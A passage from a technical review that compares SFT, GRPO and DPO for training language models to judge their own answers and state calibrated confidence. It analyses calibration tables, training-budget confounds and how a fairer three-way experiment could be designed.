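DPO's decline on these tasks comes mostly from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The small number of errors can't explain a drop that large. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose to 0.851, and with documents it fell slightly to 0.850.

Average accuracy on the three tasks stayed between 73% and 74% with every method. The differences in AUROC and ECE are therefore unlikely to come from the models getting better or worse at answering. They may come from that on the fixed-answer tasks, where SFT raised accuracy by almost seven points. SFT slightly lowered accuracy on trivia without documents, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

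### Where No turns into Yes

Xie and colleagues also sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows these groups for TriviaQA without documents, from least to most confident. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct answers and the second is the average verdict probability.

| Group | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
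| 1 | 16.5 / 0.00 | 5.3 / 0.12 | 14.4 / 0.00 | 13.9 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 20.9 / 0.00 | 8.1 / 0.17 | 14.4 / 0.00 | 16.3 / 0.00 |
| 3 | 23.9 / 0.23 | 15.2 / 0.23 | 16.7 / 0.00 | 17.8 / 0.00 |
| 4 | 34.3 / 0.98 | 23.3 / 0.31 | 30.2 / 0.00 | 27.1 / 0.00 |
| 5 | 45.4 / 1.00 | 44.0 / 0.46 | 44.4 / 0.01 | 41.8 / 0.29 |
| 6 | 59.5 / 1.00 | 63.8 / 0.64 | 66.6 / 0.96 | 62.2 / 1.00 |
| 7 | 73.8 / 1.00 | 81.3 / 0.78 | 79.5 / 1.00 | 88.5 / 1.00 |
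| 8 | 82.2 / 1.00 | 90.8 / 0.86 | 89.0 / 1.00 | 86.7 / 1.00 |
| 9 | 91.2 / 1.00 | 95.8 / 0.91 | 92.7 / 1.00 | 90.0 / 1.00 |
| 10 | 94.3 / 1.00 | 97.6 / 0.94 | 96.3 / 1.00 | 88.5 / 1.00 |

The starting model switches from a likely No to an almost certain Yes between groups of answers that are 24% and 34% correct. It therefore accepts many answers that are more likely wrong than right. After GRPO the switch happens between 44% and 67%, and after DPO between 42% and 62%, which fits the predicted 50%. Xie and colleagues also noticed this, and wrote that the two methods "calibrate" the threshold (the quotation marks are theirs).

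With documents, the agreement is weaker. The GRPO model gives a near-certain No (0.015) to a group that is 53% correct, then switches to Yes by the next group, which is 77% correct. The training data description lists TriviaQA but not the version with documents, so the model may be applying a threshold it learned on a slightly different task.

The moved threshold explains why ECE fell on TriviaQA while accuracy hardly changed. It also makes "overconfidence" a poor description of what GRPO did there. The starting model's verdict probability averaged 0.72 on questions it got right 54% of the time. After GRPO, the average was 0.50, slightly below the model's accuracy. The remaining problem was saturation. The fourth group is right 30% of the time but gets a verdict probability of 0, while the seventh is right 80% of the time and gets 1.

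SFT produced graded verdict probabilities that track accuracy throughout, although they span a somewhat narrower range. The least confident group has an average probability of 0.12 and is right 5% of the time, while the most confident group averages 0.94 and is right 98% of the time.

The groups also allow a rough comparison of the share of right verdicts, which GRPO was trained to maximise. If we take the group averages at face value, about 71% of the starting model's verdicts on TriviaQA were right. GRPO raised this to about 80% and DPO to about 79%. The SFT model would reach about 83% if a verdict probability above one half counted as Yes. The difference between the theoretical optima of SFT and GRPO can't explain SFT's lead, because a fully trained GRPO model should do at least as well on this measure. The SFT model had learned to separate right answers from wrong ones better. Its three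 least confident groups contain far fewer right answers than GRPO's do.

### Ties among saturated verdicts

DPO's low AUROC doesn't follow from its theoretical optimum and may partly result from how Xie and colleagues read the probabilities. When "No" falls outside the twenty most likely tokens, the verdict probability is exactly 1, so all such answers tie and can't be ranked against each other.

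*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which uses Yes-or-No verdicts to check evidence in the memory of AI agents, shows how extreme such verdicts can be. Its method reads the hundred most likely tokens and ranks verdicts by their log-odds, because the normalised probability rounds to 1 and hides small differences. But between 84% and 99% of the scores from Google's Gemma model still hit the hundred-token limit. The extreme verdicts were real, although the usual reading couldn't distinguish between them. A check of the full vocabulary on 153 judgements by Gemma and Qwen models found that the losing verdict had a median probability of about one in ten billion.

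The DPO columns of Xie and colleagues' table look like what tied verdict probabilities would produce. On TriviaQA, the four most confident groups are 88.5%, 86.7%, 90.0% and 88.5% correct, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence. On GSM8K, nine of the ten groups have an average verdict probability of 1.000, and their accuracy varies irregularly between 93% and 98%. The published numbers don't show whether DPO destroyed the ordering or the measurement lost it, but log-odds from the full vocabulary would.

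GRPO preserved more of the ranking within the model's verdicts. On TriviaQA, accuracy rises steadily from 79.5% to 96.3% across the four most confident groups. If the verdicts were reduced to Yes or No, with the cutoff between the fifth and sixth groups, the AUROC would be about 0.81. The reported value is 0.869, so even though nearly all the probabilities round to 0 or 1, the differences between them still carry useful information.

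Whatever its cause, the saturation is a practical problem for anyone who needs to set a threshold. *Memory Is a Derivation* gave up on tuning one for Gemma and Llama and used whichever verdict was more likely.

### Deciding when to retrieve documents

Xie and colleagues tested how much calibration helps a system that retrieves documents only when needed. The model first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. If its verdict probability is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system keeps whichever answer has the higher verdict probability.

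| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.86 |
| Start | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.09 |
| Start | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.62 |
| Start | always retrieve | 100% | 17.77 |
| SFT | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.76 |
| SFT | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.31 |
| SFT | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.75 |
| SFT | 0.90 | 83.5% | 19.66 |
| SFT | always retrieve | 100% | 19.75 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model got 95% of the maximum gain while retrieving documents for 58% of questions. The starting model had no similar trade-off at any threshold tested. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the retrieval rate from 25.0% to 30.6%, because so few of its verdict probabilities lie between those values.

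The other benefit Xie and colleagues report, more accuracy gained per retrieval, is less convincing. They compare the SFT model's gain at 19.4% retrieval with the starting model's at 25.0%, which favors the SFT model because the first retrievals are naturally the most valuable. At 21.5% retrieval, the starting model comes closer, gaining 0.37 points per percentage point of retrieval against the SFT model's 0.43. Each gain is also measured from that model's own accuracy without documents, which SFT had lowered by 1.7 points. In absolute terms, the starting model gets about 62.1% of questions right with 21.5% retrieval, and the SFT model about 60.8% with 19.4%.

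Here, SFT mainly adds control over how often the system retrieves. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model avoids 42% of retrievals and answers about 71.3% of questions correctly, compared with 72.0% for the starting model when it retrieves every time. Xie and colleagues did not run this test on the GRPO and DPO models.

### SFT after reinforcement learning

Based on these results, Xie and colleagues recommend adding a short round of SFT on self-distilled data after reinforcement learning. Their evidence is the SFT run, because they regard its starting model as already trained by reinforcement learning. They did not apply SFT to their own GRPO model.

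The starting model's link to GRPO may be indirect. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its flagship models in a four-stage process that included GRPO, but trained the smaller ones, including the 4-billion-parameter model, by distillation. The small model first learned from text that larger models had written. It then generated its own outputs and was trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of a larger model. Saturated probabilities could pass from teacher to student this way, which would explain why the small model's verdicts were so extreme. Xie and colleagues used a later release, called 2507, whose training may have been different. Their run shows that SFT can undo saturation in a finished model, but not whether it works equally well straight after GRPO.

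Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea more closely for answer probability in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They took four models that other developers had trained on human preferences, three with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, and accuracy rose by one to four points. On science questions not included in the training, ECE also fell for all four models, from 8.5–13.3% to 2.3–6.9%.

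However, calibration also depended on what the model was trained to predict. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of the question as well as the answer, instead of the answer alone, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor, and they had to add an explicit penalty for miscalibration. Training on either target maximises likelihood, so a likelihood objective does not by itself guarantee calibrated answers.

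Longer training can also undo the benefit. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the average log probability of models' output over ten passes through their fine-tuning data. This average often rose between passes while the quality of the output fell. It differs from a verdict probability, but the result fits the earlier concern about memorised examples.

### Replication and later use

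Nobody seems to have fully replicated the three-way comparison. The closest work is by Yaldiz and colleagues, who compared SFT and GRPO on answer probability. They also found that SFT greatly reduced ECE while GRPO did little to reduce it, although their GRPO models were about 3% more accurate than their SFT models.

Other researchers have mostly cited the finding without testing it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six leading models judge authorship, credits Xie and colleagues with a mechanistic explanation of why the methods differ. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, cite the same work as showing that models trained with reinforcement learning are overconfident. They cite it when explaining why stated confidence needs to be calibrated, but Xie and colleagues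 measured token probabilities and never asked their models to state a confidence level.

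## What equal data, steps and rewards leave uncontrolled

Xie and colleagues gave SFT, GRPO and DPO the same training examples and 1,600 steps each, which they present as a fair comparison. But the amount of training in a step differs between the methods, and each uses different information from the same example. The choice of starting model and settings can also favour one method over another.

### What 1,600 steps contain

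The training set had 35,000 examples. The table shows how much of it each method used, assuming that GRPO's stated batch size of 32 means 32 prompts.

| | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per step | 32 examples | 32 prompts, 8 outputs each | 16 pairs |
| Data over 1,600 steps | 51,200 examples | 51,200 prompts, 409,600 outputs | 25,600 pairs |
| Passes through the training set | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
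| Weight updates | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.0000025 |
| Weight on staying near the reference model | none | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The DPO run ended before completing one pass through the data, leaving at least 9,400 examples unused, while the SFT run used nearly half of the examples twice. The number of prompts GRPO covered is less certain. If its batch size of 32 refers to sampled outputs, each step covered only four prompts and the whole run covered 6,400, or 18% of the training set. The listed mini-batch size of 16 splits each batch in two, so GRPO updated the model twice per step.

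Only some of this data was for training the models to judge answers. Xie and colleagues took 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks, but they list six question sets plus "self-evaluation variants". If those variants are the seventh task, SFT processed about 7,300 verdict examples and DPO about 3,700.

Sampling eight outputs per prompt helps GRPO less with verdicts than with mathematics. Eight attempts at a math problem can contain eight different mistakes, but the reward for one Yes-or-No verdict already reveals the right label. GRPO also gets no training signal when all eight verdicts agree, which must have been common at first. On TriviaQA without documents, the starting model's average verdict probability was 0.001 or less, or rounded to 1.000, in eight of the ten confidence groups. Eight verdicts sampled on an answer from those groups would include both a Yes and a No less than 1% of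 the time. If the training answers were similar, about 80% of the trivia verdict prompts initially gave GRPO almost no training signal. SFT got a signal from all of them, and the strongest from those where the model was confidently wrong.

Xie and colleagues list AdamW as the optimiser for SFT. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move. If all three runs used AdamW, each DPO update moved the weights about half as far as an SFT update.

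The penalties differ even more. By the earlier formulas, GRPO's textbook penalty lets the log-odds for a 55% pool move about 25 times as far as DPO's does. GRPO also stops rewarding a change once an output's probability has moved about 20% since the model produced it. This slows each step but does not change where training ends up.

Equal steps can also leave the methods at different stages of training. More steps would make GRPO's and DPO's verdict probabilities more extreme but hardly change SFT's, unless the SFT model started to memorise its examples. A second pass through the data might improve DPO's ranking of answers but probably wouldn't bring DPO's ECE closer to SFT's.

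### Where DPO's rejected outputs come from

DPO needs a rejected output to pair with each SFT target, so its training data must include information that the SFT data does not contain. Xie and colleagues added this information in two ways.

For the fixed-answer tasks and the verdicts, the DPO pairs used a wrong label picked at random. This is harmless for verdicts, which have only one wrong label. But a CommonsenseQA question has four wrong options, and the random choice ignores how likely the model is to pick each one. Many pairs would therefore train the model to avoid an option it was already unlikely to choose. SFT lowers all the wrong options at once, in proportion to their current probability, and GRPO compares the right option with whatever the model samples, so both focus more on the model's likely mistakes than random pairs do.

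For mathematics and trivia answers, the rejected output was an empty string. The model almost never gives an empty answer, so these pairs contain no realistic mistake. DPO can also lower its loss on them without improving the answer. The loss depends on how much the preferred output's log probability has risen since the start of training, minus the same change for the rejected output. With $b = 0.05$, the implied preference reaches 90% when this difference is 44, since $\sigma(0.05 \times 44) \approx 0.90$. Training can reach that difference just by making the model less and less likely to stop immediately.

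Xie and colleagues had already sampled wrong answers to the same kinds of question for the verdict examples, and could have used them as the rejected outputs instead of empty strings. Their DPO run therefore provides little evidence about how well DPO teaches a model to answer when the pairs contain real errors. The verdict pairs are sound, though, so the empty strings don't directly explain why the DPO-trained model ranked its own GSM8K solutions so poorly.

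### Which answers the models judge

The verdict examples came from the starting model, but in the test each trained model judged its own answers. If training makes a model more accurate, verdicts calibrated to its old answers will be too pessimistic about the new ones. That effect is small here, since the largest change in accuracy on the three verdict tasks was SFT's gain of 2.1 percentage points on GSM8K.

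A larger concern is that the three trained models judged different answers. Two models can both get 5% of problems wrong, but one model's errors can be easier to notice. A difference in AUROC then reflects both how well the models judge and how hard their errors are to notice.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer, then used two tests to separate how well a model judges from what it writes. In one test, each model wrote and scored its own text. In the other, every model scored the same text, written by the untrained model. The shared text shows which model judges better, while the self-written text is closer to what users get.

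Xie and colleagues also don't report the share of correct answers among the training examples, and this share affects the three methods unequally. For the earlier model that is right 90% of the time, training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers lowers SFT's best verdict by 2.2 log-odds and raises GRPO's threshold for a Yes to 90%. DPO multiplies SFT's change by $1/b$, so at $b = 0.05$ its best verdict falls by 44 log-odds. A mix that only slightly miscalibrates SFT could reverse many of the GRPO and DPO models' verdicts.

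### One saturated model and one run per method

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, and is often wrong, is a harder starting point for GRPO and DPO than for SFT, because GRPO and DPO penalize moving away from the reference model even where it is wrong.

Xie and colleagues wanted this kind of starting model because they were testing whether SFT could repair calibration after reinforcement learning. Their experiment is better suited to that question than to finding which method best teaches self-assessment. To compare the methods, they would also need to test a model whose verdicts were still graded.

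The paper reports results for one model, with one setting for each method. The setting is especially important for DPO, which in theory gives calibrated verdicts at $b = 1$ if the reference model is undecided. A poor result at $b = 0.05$ is therefore only indirect evidence about DPO in general. The paper also reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much its results would vary by chance. SFT's lead in ECE is probably not due to chance, because it holds on all seven tasks, but GRPO's tiny change in average AUROC could easily be.

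### What a binary reward can compare

Only GRPO uses a reward. SFT learns from the same right-or-wrong labels through its training targets, and DPO through its preference pairs, so "the same reward" can only mean the same labels. Whether that makes the comparison fair depends on the score used to compare the methods.

The table applies the theoretical optima from earlier to three equally large pools of answers that are 55%, 70% and 90% correct. The reference model is undecided, DPO uses $b = 0.05$, and GRPO has no penalty. A verdict probability above one half counts as a Yes.

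| | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.283 | 0.278 |

All three methods train the model to get as many verdicts right as possible, which here means saying Yes to every answer. If the model gets fewer right with one method, it learned less well or had a worse training budget, and the comparison is informative.

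GRPO's binary reward does not train the model to be calibrated, so when GRPO has a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the other methods, the result is mainly evidence against using that reward.

Zhang and colleagues changed only the reward formula, which compares the model's stated score with the factual accuracy of each sentence. On the shared text, GRPO's calibration error was 2.5% with a logarithmic formula and 10.8% with a linear one. Their SFT model had an error of 9.0% when it learned from the same kind of labels as GRPO, so whether GRPO beat SFT depended on the formula.

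### How other comparisons differ

The other studies that compare these methods, including the one by Yaldiz and colleagues, also have control problems. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation on mathematics. In on-policy distillation, a larger model supplies target probabilities for text written by the model being trained. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and GRPO on stated confidence. Of the four studies below, only LoVeC includes DPO.

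| Study | What SFT learned from | What GRPO learned from | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Correct options for 500 questions, 5 passes | The same questions, 20 passes, 32 outputs each | Only GRPO reasons before answering; checkpoints chosen on test data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Confidence scores set by GPT-4o | Scores from a frozen copy of the model being trained | GRPO's reward also favours factual text |
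| Li and colleagues | Correct solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, 2 passes | Its own solutions, 8 per problem, with a binary reward | Problems that the larger model failed drop out of the SFT data |
| Guo and colleagues | A score based on word overlap with the reference answer, or one of four confidence levels | A reward based on stated confidence and whether the answer was right | Target and method change together |

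Yaldiz and colleagues gave SFT and GRPO the most unequal training budgets of the studies compared here. For each task, SFT processed 2,500 targets, while GRPO generated 320,000 outputs, 128 times as many, with a learning rate five times as high. The GRPO model could also write up to 256 tokens before answering. Any of these advantages may explain its higher accuracy. Reasoning also affects confidence, because the text before the final letter has usually already determined the choice. For both methods, Yaldiz and colleagues kept the checkpoint that performed best on the test set. This inflates the reported accuracy, possibly more for GRPO, whose longer run could provide more checkpoints to choose from.

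Zhang and colleagues came closer to equal training. All their models had one pass of SFT to learn the output format, then a second pass of SFT, GRPO or DPO. SFT and DPO used labels from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which checked each sentence against retrieved evidence. GRPO needs new labels throughout training, and GPT-4o would have cost too much, so a frozen copy of the trained model checked the sentences instead.

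The researchers then repeated SFT and DPO with labels from the smaller model. On the shared text, SFT's calibration error fell from 15.2% to 9.0%, while DPO's rose from 5.0% to 9.8%, eliminating DPO's large lead in calibration. DPO still ranked sentences better, with a correlation of 58.0% between confidence and factual accuracy, compared with 49.6% for SFT.

The SFT baseline in that study may also have a problem. The model that GRPO started from, after one pass of SFT, has exactly the same three scores as the finished SFT model, which should have had two passes. Either the second pass changed none of the scores, or the table reports the SFT model after only one pass. If the table reports the one-pass model, GRPO and DPO had twice as much training as the SFT baseline.

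In that study, the two outputs in each DPO pair contained the same sentences with different confidence scores. The preferred output had the labeller's scores, and the rejected one had other scores chosen at random. If the right score was 9, the rejected score could be 8 or 0, and DPO treats both as equally wrong. GRPO's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gave the model information that the pairs left out.

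Li and colleagues say that using the same base model and problems lets them attribute differences in calibration to the training method. But their SFT model learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, while the GRPO model learned from its own, so a difference between them could come from either the method or the source of the reasoning. SFT on the model's own correct solutions would have separated these two effects. They repeated their experiments five times, but only by sampling new outputs from the same trained models, so the repetitions don't measure variation between training runs.

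Guo and colleagues trained the GRPO model to predict whether its answer was right, but trained one SFT baseline to predict how many words the answer shared with the reference. A partly matching answer can get a middling target from the second measure and still count as wrong in the test. They also found that replacing decimal probabilities with whole-number scores, while keeping the same reward, raised GRPO's ECE from 0.133 to 0.234. To isolate the effect of the training method, the SFT baselines would need the same target and format as GRPO.

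### A better-controlled comparison

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) uses tighter controls to compare GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with SFT. Xie and colleagues built their mathematics and trivia targets in much the same way.

The task was to apply a series of filters and other operations to a range of integers and give a single number, which a program could check exactly. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and used the same questions, checker and limit on output length. Chaudhry used each method to train three copies of the model on each of three question sets, with a different random seed for each copy.

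Before any training, Chaudhry wrote down the main predictions and a rule for what would count as an effect. A difference had to exceed twice the standard deviation between seeds and be in the same direction on a set of harder problems. Chaudhry tuned only the baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using 27 trial runs, while GRPO used one recipe taken largely from earlier work. If GRPO won, poor tuning of the baseline would be an unlikely explanation.

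GRPO got 77.8% of test problems correct and rejection-sampling fine-tuning got 66.9%, a lead of 10.9 points. Both methods used the same 73 questions, which the starting model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, but GRPO drew 19,200 samples and rejection-sampling fine-tuning had 14,016. On two other sets of 100 questions, both methods had 19,200 samples, and GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But they suggest that the extra samples don't account for most of the lead.

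Several further checks address other explanations:

- **Reward.** With a random reward, GRPO's accuracy fell to 47.7%, below the starting model's 67.3%. A reward for merely stating a final answer gave 63.7%. The gain therefore depended on rewarding correct answers.
- **Fresh samples.** Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning three times, each time from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Part of GRPO's advantage seems to come from learning from its current outputs.
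- **Output length.** GRPO's answers ran into the length limit more often. Even if every cut-off answer from its rival counted as right and every one of GRPO's as wrong, GRPO would lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

Chaudhry predicted that rejection-sampling fine-tuning would recover most of GRPO's advantage if trained only on the 73 informative questions, but it scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. Because Chaudhry wrote the prediction down, readers can tell that this result was a surprise.

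Even in this design, GRPO made 300 weight updates, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning made between 1,664 and 6,920. Chaudhry left this unequal on purpose, because GRPO also learns from wrong samples and rejection-sampling fine-tuning is meant to train repeatedly on correct ones. The experiment also covers only one artificial task and one model. It measures accuracy and never has the model judge its own answers, so the results support GRPO for learning to solve problems but don't show which method is better for self-assessment.

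It found that the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.9 points, and that testing the same trained model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. This variation is a reason to be cautious about studies with a single run.

### A fair three-way test

A fair test of SFT, GRPO and DPO could combine these controls with others that are possible when models are trained to give verdicts. The experimenter would first sample answers from a fixed model and check them against an answer key, keeping right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. Each method would then train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched on for verdicts and off for answers. Training would therefore leave the model's answers unchanged, so the three trained models would all judge the same answers, and each would be judging its own.

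With 20,000 labelled answers in batches of 32, one pass takes 625 updates. SFT would train on the right verdict for each answer, DPO would train on the right verdict paired with the wrong one, and GRPO would sample eight verdicts per answer and make one update per batch. The three methods would then use the same labels and number of updates but different amounts of compute, which the experimenter should report separately. Testing the models at several points during training would show whether the best method depends on when training stops.

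A separate run is needed to measure how much GRPO loses from groups in which all the verdicts agree. A verdict has only two possible outputs, each with a known reward, so this run can calculate GRPO's average update exactly, without sampling.

Each method should get the same number of trial runs, and those for GRPO and DPO should vary $b$ as well as the learning rate. The experimenter should choose the settings by Brier score on separate validation questions, then train at least three copies with different seeds. The test should also include at least two model families, with both saturated and graded starting verdicts. To compare calibration fairly, GRPO also needs a run with a reward that favours calibrated confidence.

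Another useful control is SFT on shuffled verdicts. If the trainer randomly reassigns the Yes and No labels among the answers, the model can learn only the overall share of correct answers. On a test set with the same share, its ECE could be close to zero while its AUROC stayed near 0.5. Any method that improves ECE without beating this control on AUROC or the Brier score has not taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones.

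The test set needs enough wrong answers to estimate AUROC precisely. With 77 wrong answers, about as many as the GRPO model gave on GSM8K, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

An experimenter can use the formulas to make predictions before training. If the starting verdicts are undecided, the three methods should get about the same share of verdicts right, and SFT should have the lowest ECE among the runs with ordinary settings. DPO should match SFT's AUROC when the experimenter ranks answers by log-odds from the full vocabulary. If DPO still ranks them worse, tied probabilities can't explain the gap, so its training has failed to learn or preserve the order.

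## When the model states its confidence as a number

SFT produced the best-calibrated token probabilities in Xie and colleagues' comparison. But in two studies where models write their confidence as a number, SFT gave worse calibration than GRPO in the main tests, and worse than DPO in the one study that included DPO. One likely reason is that a model can assign sensible probabilities to the possible numbers and still write one that is far too high.

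### How far SFT falls behind

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, using topics from WildHallucination, a set of 7,919 people, places and things that users had discussed with chatbots. GPT-4o rated the accuracy of the sentences, and two people also rated 312 of them to check its ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average of the two people's ratings, and the two people's ratings correlated at 0.91 with each other.

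The table shows results when every model scored the same fixed text. Training included no biographies or PopQA topics from the other two test sets. All values are percentages, and the calibration error is a version of ECE for graded ratings.

| Test set | Measure | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucination | Calibration error | 6.0 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| | Brier score | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
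| | Rank correlation | 9.1 | 51.1 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Biographies | Calibration error | 24.1 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| | Brier score | 20.9 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| | Rank correlation | 1.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| PopQA | Calibration error | 23.7 | 25.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| | Brier score | 21.7 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| | Rank correlation | 4.9 | 52.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 |

SFT did worst of the three methods on every measure. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B, SFT again did worst on all nine measures, and DPO had a lower calibration error than GRPO on each test set.

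SFT taught the Llama model to tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. On WildHallucination, the correlation between its scores and the ratings rose from 9.1% to 51.1%. But its calibration error more than doubled because the scores were too high. GRPO improved on SFT mainly in calibration, with an error of only 2.5%. It improved ranking less, with a correlation six points higher than SFT's.

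The size of the gap is uncertain because of the earlier doubts about the SFT baseline's training and labels. SFT also had the lowest ECE on short trivia questions, at 2.0%, compared with 6.3% for GRPO and 6.9% for DPO. But its AUROC was 0.563, barely better than guessing, while GRPO reached 0.692 and DPO 0.712.

Guo and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason about a question, answer it and then state one confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. Their GRPO reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. The table gives their results on 500 questions that require combining several facts.

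| | Start | SFT, word-overlap target | SFT, four confidence levels | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right answers | 24.5% | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| ECE | 0.357 | 0.226 | 0.204 | 0.036 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 | 88.5% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 3.2% |

The SFT models became less accurate, while the GRPO model became more accurate. SFT used the starting model's own reasoning and answers and changed only the confidence at the end, so nothing in the training favored right answers. GRPO's reward can reach 1 for a right answer but never exceeds 0 for a wrong one, so it trains the answers as well as the confidence.

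GRPO's ECE of 0.036 may be too favourable. A second table in the same paper lists what appears to be the same model, with the same accuracy, but gives its ECE as 0.133. If accuracy and the Brier score use the same definition of a right answer, the average reward should equal accuracy minus the Brier score. The Brier score would then be 0.064 in the first table, where the average reward is 0.210, and 0.164 in the second, where it is 0.110. The second score is close to the 0.166 that Guo and colleagues report on a broader test. The first table's calibration figures may count partly matching answers as right. The second table also puts the starting model's ECE at 0.647 instead of 0.357, so its 0.133 can't be compared directly with the SFT results. GRPO probably does lead, since few of its wrong answers have high confidence in either table, but the size of its lead is unclear.

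### The most likely number and the average

Suppose a model gives ten answers that it can't tell apart, and seven are correct. The trainer labels the correct answers 10 and the wrong ones 0, then uses SFT to teach the model to write those scores. If $s_{10}$ and $s_0$ are the probabilities the model puts on the two scores, the average loss is

$$-0.7\ln s_{10} - 0.3\ln s_0$$

This is lowest when $s_{10} = 0.7$ and $s_0 = 0.3$. These probabilities are calibrated, just like the verdict probabilities that SFT produces. But the user sees only the number the model writes. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the model writes 10 for all ten answers, stating 100% confidence in each when only 70% of them are correct.

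| How the user gets a confidence | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 1 every time | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score sampled at random | 1 for 70% of answers, 0 for 30% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Average of all scores, weighted by probability | 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 |

Sampling a score at random is even worse than taking the most likely one, because the model can't distinguish the three wrong answers from the right ones and so gives zeros to both. Averaging the scores, weighted by probability, recovers the 0.7, but this requires access to the token probabilities, which stated confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

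GRPO with a quadratic reward behaves differently. If the reward is minus the squared difference between the stated confidence $x$ and the outcome, always writing $x$ earns an average of

$$-(x - 0.7)^2 - 0.21$$

Writing 10 earns −0.30, writing 0 earns −0.70, and writing 7 earns −0.21, the highest reward available. The model's expected reward is the average of the rewards for all the scores, weighted by the probability it gives each score. Under GRPO, the model therefore does best by putting all its probability on 7.

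This is the same saturation that made GRPO's verdict probabilities useless as confidence values. A model that is certain of its output must report 0 or 1 when its only choices are Yes and No, but with eleven scores it can be certain of its output and still report an intermediate score such as 7. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging with Confidence* that, for any true probability, the best policy under such a reward always writes that probability, and any randomness in the number lowers the expected reward.

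SFT makes a model overconfident when most answers in the pool are right, because the most likely label is then 10, and underconfident when most are wrong, because the most likely label is then 0. As this predicts, Zhang and colleagues' SFT model was overconfident on text that was about 73% accurate. Guo and colleagues' SFT models got fewer than a quarter of their answers exactly right, so they may have been underconfident. The lowest target for the first of these models was 0.05. A model that always stated 0.05 and was right 21% of the time would have an ECE of 0.16 and no overconfident wrong answers. The measured values were fairly close, at 0.226 and 7.3%, although the SFT model's targets were more varied.

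Zhang and colleagues also looked at which tokens their models assigned the highest probability as the next score. After an accurate sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model ranked the scores in order from 10 down to 0, while the SFT model's ranking began 10, 0, 1, 4, 8. After an inaccurate sentence about an AI model called MiniGPT4, the GRPO model's ranking began 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, while the SFT model's began 0, 10, 1, 4, 2. The DPO model's ranking was mostly in order but included some irrelevant tokens.

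They conclude that SFT had not learned how the scores relate to each other. SFT's loss does little to teach this, because it treats a 9 as just as wrong as a 0 when the label is 10. But even a good SFT model should show some disorder. If it can't tell whether a sentence is true, and most labels are near the ends of the scale, then 0 and 10 should be its two most likely scores. The jumbled middle scores are better evidence that the tested model had learned the scale poorly, although two sentences are a small sample.

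Guo and colleagues compared a single stated number with an average more directly. They sampled several responses to each question and measured what share were right. Before training, the confidence stated under greedy decoding correlated with that share at 0.180, while the average confidence over the sampled responses correlated at 0.311. After GRPO, the figures were 0.524 and 0.561, so averaging helped less. The spread of stated confidence within a question also about halved, from 0.121 to 0.062. Both changes fit the idea that GRPO concentrates probability on one informative number. However, the sampled responses differed in their answers as well as their confidence scores, and the comparison did not include an SFT model.

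### Why DPO also beat SFT

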